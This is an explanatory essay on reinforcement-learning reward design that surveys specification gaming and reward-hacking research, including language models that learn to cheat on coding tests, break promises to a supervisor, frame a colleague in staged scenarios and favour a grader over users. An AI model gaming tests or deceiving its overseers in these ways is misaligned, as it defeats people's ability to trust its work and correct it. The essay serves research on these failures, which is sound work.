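The argument starts from how a common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, uses the reward. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a preference for each action. The probability of an action is the exponential of its preference, divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the actions. The agent picks an action at random with these probabilities, receives a reward R and changes its preferences:

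- For the action it took, it adds α(R − b)(1 − p).
- For every other action, it subtracts α(R − b)p.

Here p is the action's probability before the change, α sets the step size, and b is the average reward of comparable attempts.

Suppose a coding agent can either solve a problem or copy the expected answers from the test file. Its preferences for the two actions both start at 0, so each has a probability of 50%. The agent copies, the tests pass, and the reward R is 1. With α at 1 and b at 0, the preference for copying rises to 0.5, the preference for solving falls to −0.5, and the probability of copying next time rises to 73%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to 88%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 27%. The reward sets only the size and direction of the change in the probability of whichever action the agent took.

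The formula does not include the reward for the other action, so the update would be the same even if an honest solution would have earned 100. This agent would soon receive that reward, because it still solves the problem 27% of the time. But a language model has far more possible answers than it could ever try, and an answer it never produces doesn't receive the reward that would make it more likely.

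*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in which Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four open models on programming problems with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to use them under most settings, even though the prompt also asked them not to. When the models knew about the loopholes only from documents they had trained on earlier, two of the four never learned to cheat, although the reward for cheating was the same.

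### Several lessons from one reward

Giving each action its own preference is a simplification. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to many actions, so an update strengthens the computation that led to the rewarded action, along with other behaviour that depends on that computation. An observer often can't tell which computation produced the action.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. During training, "go to the coin," "run right" and "do whatever earns reward" all lead to the same actions and the same reward, so the reward can't determine which of them the agent learns. That depends on what the network already computes and what it learns most easily.

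Turner concludes that high reward in training is no evidence that an agent wants reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything else that reliably accompanies high reward. Evolution, for instance, selected people for leaving descendants, yet many people use contraception. Turner also argued that an agent with no concept of reward can't act for the sake of it, so training has no such motive to strengthen. He has since withdrawn that point for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

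On this view, even a reward that meets all of Bowling and colleagues' conditions might train an agent to pursue the wrong goal. Their theorem establishes which rankings of histories a reward can reproduce, but not what an agent trained on that reward will try to do in a level where the coin is on the left.

### Agents that plan

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. The writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms, as reported in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum. An agent can use a model to predict rewards and search for the plan with the highest predicted reward. The robot that drove into lava worked this way. Such an agent is designed to pursue predicted reward, and it can choose an action it has never tried if its model predicts a high enough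 reward.

Many planning agents fall between these cases because they judge plans by a learned value function, an estimate of future reward. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* that training moves this estimate towards the true reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. In his example, a person refuses an addictive drug because they act on their learned values, which rate taking it as bad, although the brain's built-in reward function would rate it highly. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's pleasant effect, which amounts to editing their own reward function.

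That is good for the person, but a designer is in the position of the reward function. If an agent's learned values favour copying itself to another computer, a penalty after it has done so is too late.

Making the learned values match the reward more closely isn't a complete answer, because they would also match the reward's mistakes, such as a high reward for praise obtained by threats. Byrnes considers stopping the training of an agent's values before they fit the reward this closely. The agent would then have to extend half-formed values to situations its training never covered, and he offers no solution to this dilemma.

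Byrnes wants researchers to build a field of reward function design to study which rewards could produce agents that aren't ruthless. Almost every reward in use depends only on what the agent visibly does. A penalty for lying is therefore also a penalty for getting caught lying, and Byrnes expects a capable agent to learn to avoid getting caught. Human brains seem to work differently, since a person can feel rewarded by a thought alone, such as realising that a puzzling remark an hour ago was a compliment. Byrnes takes human social instincts as evidence that some reward function can lead to concern for others. He has hypotheses about how these instincts work, but no reward function that a programmer could use.

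### What cheating teaches a language model

If reward strengthens computations and not just actions, the same reward for the same action could have different effects depending on why the agent acted. Researchers at Anthropic reported such a result in November 2025, using programming tasks from the company's own training. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the result with an open model.

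In one experiment, researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. They then scored the model on ten measures of wider misbehaviour. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor and two from staged scenarios, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. The misbehaviour scores rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

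In other runs, Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. They kept the same reward rule, and the model still learned to cheat, but its scores for wider misbehaviour stayed very close to those of models that had never cheated.

This result is hard to explain if reward is the agent's goal, because framing a colleague had never earned reward. It makes more sense if training strengthened the reasons behind the cheating. Cheating against instructions may strengthen a model's general willingness to do wrong, while a model that has permission to cheat is following its instructions. But the prompts also affected training, since permission can make a model start cheating sooner, and the scores don't measure whether reward was either model's goal.

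Jose and Stastny then tried to change what the model would learn from reinforcement learning by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to expose faults in tests. The model came to endorse this view, even in debate and under hostile questioning. After the same reinforcement learning, however, it misbehaved more than it had without the documents. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs with neither the documents nor permission.

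Documents with a different message had the intended effect. About 19,000 of them linked cheating on tests with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it used that kind of moral reasoning much more often, an increase that didn't occur without the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could create a new association but couldn't break the existing one between cheating and bad character. This explanation is tentative because they studied only one model and one set of tasks.

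*Countdown-Code* (2026) found a similar dependence on the prompt in two smaller models. Training on the reward had led both to exploit a loophole nearly 100% of the time when a sentence in the prompt pointed towards it, but they almost never did so when that sentence was removed.

Other attempts to reproduce the spread of misbehaviour have had mixed results. Golechha and colleagues found misbehaviour in most of their models, but much of it came from the scenario about framing a colleague. One model framed the colleague in 65% of trials but misbehaved in at most 5.5% on each of the other three tests. They found no clear benefit from giving permission, though they tested this on only one small model.

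Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found that learning to cheat led to almost no wider misbehaviour. They trained two large open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on a wide range of programming tasks and let them discover the loopholes themselves. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but neither misbehaved more in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by adding a prompt that condemned cheating as profoundly unsafe. The models' reward dipped, then recovered as they went back to cheating, but their other behaviour did not change.

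Their models also missed easy opportunities. In a maze task, a model could find the reward function by looking through the files, and it successfully exploited the function on the few occasions when it looked. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training had taught a collection of tricks and a mild inclination to use them, not a general drive for reward. This fits Turner's view well, although Yudelson and Ivanov caution that longer or better-tuned training might have produced such a drive.

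### Evidence that models do pursue reward

The best evidence against Turner's view comes from an experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this because a model pursuing the grader's approval behaves the same as one pursuing the task itself whenever the grader judges the task correctly.

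Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They used documents because a model may treat a statement about the grader in its prompt as a test.

Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They ran the experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during capabilities training that included no safety training.

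| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly followed the grader's preference over that of the company's leadership, regardless of which one favoured honesty. The pattern also extended to trivial choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's style over that of users or leadership tended to grow during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. In one case, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

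Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, one built on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, the same models Yudelson and Ivanov used. On one point of style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss model and rose much less in the Kimi model. A model can therefore become much more responsive to its grader without showing other signs of bad character.

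These results count against the prediction that trained models won't pursue reward, but they are compatible with the mechanism behind that prediction. A language model can already think about graders when reinforcement learning begins. If such a thought leads to a rewarded answer, the update strengthens it like any other. The experiment also doesn't show that o3 valued the reward number for its own sake. A model might seek a grader's approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself, and the method can't distinguish that from valuing reward itself.

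### Asking what a reward teaches

A designer who accepts Turner's account of training has to consider more than which behaviour earns the highest return. *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes's earlier reply to Silver and colleagues, gives the example of a young bird learning to sing. Giving more reward for better singing ranks songs correctly, but the bird also has to decide how much to practise, and under this reward the worst singers, who need practice most, would enjoy it least. Byrnes reports that birds evolved separate reward signals to solve this problem. The part of the brain that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, while the part that decides whether to practise gets more when the singing is poor.

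A penalty can also weaken useful behaviour and skills. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If learning changed every part of his brain to make that experience less likely, he would be less keen on camping, as intended, but also less inclined to open his eyes when he heard the sound and worse at recognising spiders.

For an artificial agent, the designer can list the lessons that would earn the same reward and vary the training so that they lead to different behaviour. Moving the coin around the level would separate "go to the coin" from "run right." Jose and Stastny's results suggest also checking what the model already associates with the behaviour and what the prompt contains during training. Asking the model about its beliefs isn't enough, since their model approved of cheating and still learned the wrong lesson from cheating.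 Højmark and colleagues recommend testing versions saved during training as well as the finished model.

Varying the tasks doesn't separate an agent that aims to do the job from one that aims for a high grade, because both earn full reward whenever the grader is right. Their rewards in training differ only when the grader is wrong, and then the agent that aims for a high grade earns more. The accuracy of the reward still matters on Turner's view, because every error the agent finds strengthens whatever led the agent to it.

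## Whether a proxy reward holds up when it is optimised

An error in a reward matters only if training leads the agent to it. The argument that a reward written in advance may fail on contact with reality runs as follows:

1. The designer checked the reward against only some of the possible situations and behaviour.
2. Training searches for the highest score, wherever it lies.
3. The agent can reach situations, or try behaviour, that the designer never checked.
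4. In some of these, the reward is high although the outcome is bad.
5. Therefore, enough training is likely to lead the agent to a bad outcome.

Optimisation means searching for the highest score, but how close a real algorithm gets to it is an empirical question. The other three premises are also empirical and can be false. For example, a designer can check every route on the three-by-three grid. In Go, where winning is the whole aim, no game has both a high reward and a bad outcome.

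*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that repeatedly keeping whatever scores well is enough to find a weakness in the reward. If a fault gives a very high score to one attempt in a thousand, a designer who inspects ten attempts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A training process that makes 5,000 attempts and keeps the best one has about a 99% chance of finding it.

The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. People usually quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exam results, which reflect what students know until the incentive to do well is strong enough to make them cheat.

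### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games.

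The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

The score is a fair measure of racing for anyone who keeps to the course, which is presumably why the assumption seemed safe. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the agent from going in circles. It also suggested inferring a sensible reward from many similar games, but if most racing games have only a small penalty for leaving the road, the agent might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

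### Other loopholes

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 cases, including the boat race, of agents that satisfy the letter of an objective but not its purpose (*Specification gaming*, 2020). Although other cases have different causes, they attribute the boat's behaviour to bad reward shaping, since the targets were meant to lead it around the course.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only a finished stack, so they added a reward for lifting the first brick. They measured the brick's height at its bottom face, and the arm flipped the brick over, which raised that face without lifting the brick. With another version of the reward, the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because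 stacking meant losing the reward for grasping before earning the one for stacking. Popov and colleagues noticed these faults by watching the arm. The policies they eventually trained stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

Agents can also exploit bugs. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on Atari games by making random changes to a neural network and combining the changes that scored best. In Q\*bert, one agent completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The platforms began to blink, the game didn't move on to the second level, and the agent quickly gained close to a million points. The researchers didn't know why, and the same network ended with a low score in 22 of 30 test runs. In another case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground.

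Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent can exploit a simulator bug because the designer made a false assumption, and that designers can make false assumptions outside simulators too. For example, the designer of a traffic control system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing software has no security holes.

The collection shows how varied the loopholes are, but not how common, because nobody has counted the rewards that worked. It also leaves out agents that search badly. In most of Chrabaszcz and colleagues' runs on the submarine game Seaquest, the agent was too weak to find a good strategy, let alone a loophole, and settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out.

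### When a proxy cannot be hacked

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict definition of when a proxy is safe to optimise. Two reward functions are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected return on one reward while lowering it on the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can score two policies equally even when the true reward differs between them, but it can't rank them in the opposite order.

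In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. One proxy gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen. Another gives a point only for the attic.

| What the robot cleans | True return | Attic and bedroom proxy | Attic-only proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
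| Attic and kitchen, on nine days out of ten | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses the true order. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom ranks cleaning the attic equal to cleaning the other two rooms. It is unhackable because it never reverses the true order of any two of the eight sets of rooms the robot could clean.

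The bottom row, which is not in the original example, lets the robot act at random. Cleaning the attic and kitchen on nine days out of ten is truly better than cleaning the attic every day, but even the attic and bedroom proxy ranks it lower. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. This holds in every environment with finitely many states and actions.

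The proof relies on the same linearity of expected return as Skalse and Abate's theorem on weighted sums. If policies are points on a map, the expected return for each reward has straight, parallel contour lines. When the contours for two rewards run at different angles, some direction from any point inside the map leads uphill on one reward and downhill on the other. Only rewards with the same contours and the same uphill direction avoid this.

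The theorem still holds if a designer considers only policies that are close to the best, or only policies that nearly always make the same choice in each state. Both sets contain a region in which a policy can be varied slightly in every direction, and the same argument applies within that region.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite list of policies, by contrast, there is always a useful proxy that is unhackable without ranking every policy identically. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail by requiring that the policies do not all lie on one straight line on the map. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward must agree with the first, reverse it or produce a tie, and none of these is a useful simplification. The 2026 paper also proves a similar impossibility result for agents that rely on a learned model of the world, but it has no matching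 guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

These results affect whether a designer can give an agent a narrow task without it harming other things people value. A reward for washing dishes does not rank all policies the same way as a reward for everything people care about, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a designer has to limit the available policies, limit the optimisation or use something other than reward.

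### Why the true return can rise and then fall

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy return and lower the true one, whether or not training would ever make that change. Karwowski and colleagues study the path that training takes and explain why optimising the proxy often improves the true return at first.

For example, a gardening robot might have six hours a day to divide between weeding, watering and standing idle. An hour of weeding is truly worth 1 point and an hour of watering 3, but the proxy gives 2 points for weeding and 1 for watering. Idle time earns nothing on either measure. The robot starts by choosing at random, and training changes its behaviour in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest.

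| Stage | Weeding | Watering | Idle | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 6 | 8 |
| Idle time used up | 4 hours | 2 hours | 0 hours | 10 | 10 |
| Proxy maximised | 6 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | 12 | 6 |
| True objective maximised | 0 hours | 6 hours | 0 hours | 6 | 18 |

At first, the robot replaces idle time with weeding, which raises both the proxy return and the true return. Once it has no idle time left, it can weed more only by watering less. Each hour it moves from watering to weeding adds 1 point to the proxy return and subtracts 2 from the true return. The robot ends up with a lower true return than when it chose at random.

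The ways of dividing the day can be drawn as a triangle, with one activity filling the whole day at each corner. In larger problems, the policies form a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, with the fixed-choice policies at its corners. Each reward points in one direction through this solid. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees, this first stretch also raises the true return. When the path hits a side, it turns and follows that side, and the new direction may lower the true return. This risk grows as training goes on, because each turn takes the path further from the proxy's direction. The risk is smaller when the angle between the two rewards is small.

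Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy first raises the true return and then lowers it. They used small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems with up to 512 states. In each run they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and made ten proxies by blending the two in different proportions. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The falls were milder for agents that gave little weight to future rewards. The 19.3% includes falls of any size, and people don't choose their proxies at random, so it is not an estimate of how often a designer's reward would fail.

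### Stopping before the fall

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of distance the policy moves is less than sin θ times what it would be if no side blocked the policy's movement.

For the gardening robot, the rate halves when the idle time runs out, because the path turns 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction. A designer who is sure that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is no more than 30 degrees can let training continue, because the true reward would then be at most 90 degrees from the new path and its return couldn't fall. The actual angle is about 71 degrees, so a designer who knew this would stop at a true return of 10, which is the best point on the path but far below the 18 points that watering all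 day would earn.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. Reward is lost because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within the angle might start to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. The designer also needs a sound estimate of the angle, because the rule may offer no protection if the real angle is larger than the estimate.

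*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, when a single parameter controls the strength of optimisation, increasing it makes the true reward either move in one direction throughout or change direction exactly once. If the true reward rises and then falls, the parameter has one best value, which the paper calls the hacking threshold. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward could look for that value without knowing any angles.

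### More capable agents and sudden drops

If better search finds more errors in the proxy, more capable agents should do worse on the true objective. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger. In other tests, they trained agents for longer, let them act more precisely or gave them better information.

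In five of the nine cases, the proxy led to a fall in the true reward. In four of those five, the true reward fell suddenly when a small increase in network size produced a different kind of behaviour.

The clearest example is a motorway junction where the agent controls some of the cars and simulated people drive the rest. The true objective includes short journey times, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the main road could drive faster, but the passengers in the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

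Whether a change counts as a failure can depend on whose objective is used to judge it. In the insulin task, larger networks did better on the proxy, which was to reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues took the true objective to be the patient's total cost, counting $1,350 for each emergency visit and $0.32 for each unit of insulin. By that measure the larger networks did worse, because they used more insulin. A patient who could afford the insulin might still prefer the larger networks' treatment.

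In some cases, greater capability did not lower the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the score.

Sudden drops are a problem for anyone planning to increase an agent's capability gradually and stop at the first sign of trouble, because the trend before the drop may look good. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector they tried scored under 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

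These networks were tiny by current standards, and the experiments cover one flawed reward at a time in narrow simulations. They show that greater capability can turn a working proxy into a harmful one, but not at what network size this would happen in other settings. More recent theory is consistent with the general pattern. Marklund and colleagues prove a result about the value of limiting an agent's abilities, which they call Goldilocks' Law, and it holds however little information a designer can convey about the true reward. They prove that a suitable limit exists, but not where it is.

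### Proxies that work only under ordinary behaviour

A high correlation between the proxy and the true objective does not make the proxy safe to optimise. Pan and colleagues found reward hacking even where the two had a strong positive correlation. In the three-answer example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the two correlate at 0.88 under the model's original probabilities, because the bad answer with the highest proxy reward is too rare to lower the correlation much.

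In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) regard Skalse and colleagues' standard as too strict to be useful, since almost no real proxy could meet it. They instead define reward hacking relative to a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as the way people usually drive. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does.

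Average speed is a reasonable proxy by this definition. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter journeys. The correlation no longer holds when cars stop indefinitely on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do. The boat race also fits the definition if the base policy is to keep to the course.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower limit on the true gain over the base policy:

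true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ′ − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and σ and σ′ are their respective standard deviations under that policy. The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's, and is zero if they are the same. Given an estimate of r, the designer can calculate everything inside the square brackets without seeing the true reward. If the result is positive, the new policy has a higher true reward than the base policy.

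For the gardening robot, with random choice as the base policy, r is 0.33. When the robot replaces its idle time with weeding, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.0 points a day, and the actual gain is 2. When it does nothing but weed, the formula guarantees only that the loss is at most 2.6 points, and the actual loss is 2. The proxy return is higher in the second case, but the robot departs much further from ordinary behaviour.

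This suggests training the agent on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty needs to be. The language-model training described earlier uses a similar penalty, the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend using the chi-squared divergence instead, because it rises much faster for behaviour that was very rare under the base policy, which is where proxies tend to fail. They also recommend applying the penalty to the situations the agent reaches, not only to its choice of action. For example, giving slightly less insulin is a small change in each action, but over many doses it can push a patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

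The idea was tested in five settings. The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four of them, with a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
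| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone always gave worse results than keeping the base policy. With the penalty, the agent did better than the base policy every time. It achieved about 85% of the improvement possible from training on the true reward in the traffic and blood sugar tasks, but only 11% in the epidemic task. A good policy for the epidemic may have to differ greatly from the base policy, which the penalty discourages. In the fifth setting, which used a language model, the chi-squared penalty did slightly better than the usual KL penalty.

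These figures are somewhat better than a designer can expect in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the most true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength that way. The designer could use the theorem to choose a strength, but would need to know the correlation.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a single proxy. The method is similar to that of the cautious robot that avoided lava by planning for the worst plausible reward, and it also depends on the set containing the right possibilities.

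### How large the loss is

Defenders of written rewards can accept all these theorems and still expect most proxies to work. After describing the boat race, OpenAI remarked that imperfect, easily measured proxies "often" work well. Four of the nine flawed proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did not lower the true reward, and the true reward did not fall in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that, with some care, people training agents have usually been able to avoid reward hacking.

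The theorem about hackable rewards also doesn't measure how much damage a proxy would do. A proxy counts as hackable whether it ranks two almost equally good policies in the wrong order or leads to disaster. Even a reversal that is no cause for concern can make a reward hackable. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would be hackable if some policy left the dishes dirty but solved climate change, even though training on dishes would never find that policy. Skalse and colleagues suggest weaker definitions that would ignore small losses or allow for how likely training is to find each policy.

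How well a proxy holds up under heavy optimisation depends partly on its largest errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, selecting for higher proxy scores keeps giving better outcomes. As extreme errors become more common, the highest scores increasingly reflect the error, and further optimisation brings no benefit or, in the worst case, does harm. The bug in Q\*bert was such an extreme error, worth nearly a million points in a game where the next best run averaged under 17,000.

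Designers can therefore reduce the risk by capping the reward, as in DQN's training on Atari games. But capping the reward at each step wouldn't have stopped the boat, because its score came from small rewards it could collect indefinitely.

The advice to optimise only moderately is also incomplete, because a designer has to know what is moderate for a particular proxy. Methods for finding out need either a sound estimate of the proxy's accuracy or occasional measurements of the true outcome. The estimate is hard to get because it has to cover behaviour the agent has not tried yet. Measurements avoid that difficulty, but they help only if they arrive before the agent has done much damage. Popov and colleagues worked in a simulator, so they could watch the arm flip a brick, then change the reward and start again.

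## What goes wrong when the outcome arrives late

A flipped brick is visible within seconds, but it can take months to find out whether a patient survived an infection or a customer regretted a purchase. This delay causes two problems for the reward designer.

If the outcome arrives at the end of a long run, the agent receives one reward for hundreds of actions and has to work out which of them contributed to it. Researchers call this credit assignment, and a better learning algorithm can help with it. If the outcome arrives only after training has ended, or after people have stopped measuring, no algorithm can learn from it. The designer then has to reward a surrogate, an earlier measurement that takes the place of the outcome.

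### A reward 500 steps away

Suppose a good outcome earns a reward of 100, but only after 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that reward counts for 100 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰ now, or about 0.66. The agent would give it up for a reward of 1 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.999, it would count for about 61, and the agent would wait. So even if the designer writes the right reward, the agent can neglect the outcome because the discount factor is too low.

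Discounting depends on the number of steps, not on how long they take. An Atari agent that makes 15 decisions a second completes 500 steps in 33 seconds, while a system that adjusts a patient's drugs every four hours takes 83 days to complete the same number.

Raising the discount factor gives later rewards more weight, but it makes learning harder because the return includes the effects of more actions and more chance events. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, a successful run makes every action in it more likely. If a run has 500 actions and only one caused the success, the update also makes the other 499 more likely, and the agent needs many runs before these errors cancel out.

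### Hints along the way

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which gives the agent something to learn from before the outcome arrives. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, the agent earned reward for riding towards the goal and received no penalty for riding away. According to their account, quoted in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal, with no penalty for the rest.

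Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of positions with the goal at the right-hand end. If the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right, going back and forth can earn more points than reaching the goal, as it did on the three-by-three grid. Subtracting 3 points for each move to the left solves this, because the added and subtracted points cancel out.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this solution into a theorem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can express how promising the state looks. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is:

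γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the extra rewards add up to:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s₂) and the third subtracts it, and so on, so only −Φ(s₀) and a term for the final state remain. The final term is 0 if the designer gives the end state a potential of 0, and in an endless run discounting shrinks it to 0. Since the agent can't change where it starts, every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

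The table gives the returns on that grid with γ = 0.9. The true reward is 1 for reaching the goal, and each square's potential is minus its distance from the goal.

| Route | True reward only | Plus 1 for each move towards the goal | Plus potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, four moves | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| One step back on the way, six moves | 0.59 | 4.38 | 4.59 |
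| Back and forth forever | 0 | 5.26 | 4.00 |

Potential-based shaping adds 4 to every route, so their order stays correct. The shaped reward therefore meets even the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, which counts a proxy as safe only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. Any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive constant, can make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows more about the environment.

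Sutton and Barto advised designers to put hints in the agent's starting estimates instead of the reward. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that an agent that receives potential-based hints as shaping rewards learns the same way as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The proof covers algorithms that keep a separate estimate for each state and action. The potential is therefore only a first guess that experience corrects, and a bad guess can slow learning. If the starting estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

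The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew that would already know how to solve the task. Practical advice can also be difficult to express as a potential. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared both kinds of shaping on a simulated running humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping hardly sped up learning, although it worked over a wider range of weights. Most successful robotics projects have used simpler shaping without the guarantee.

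### How experts write a reward

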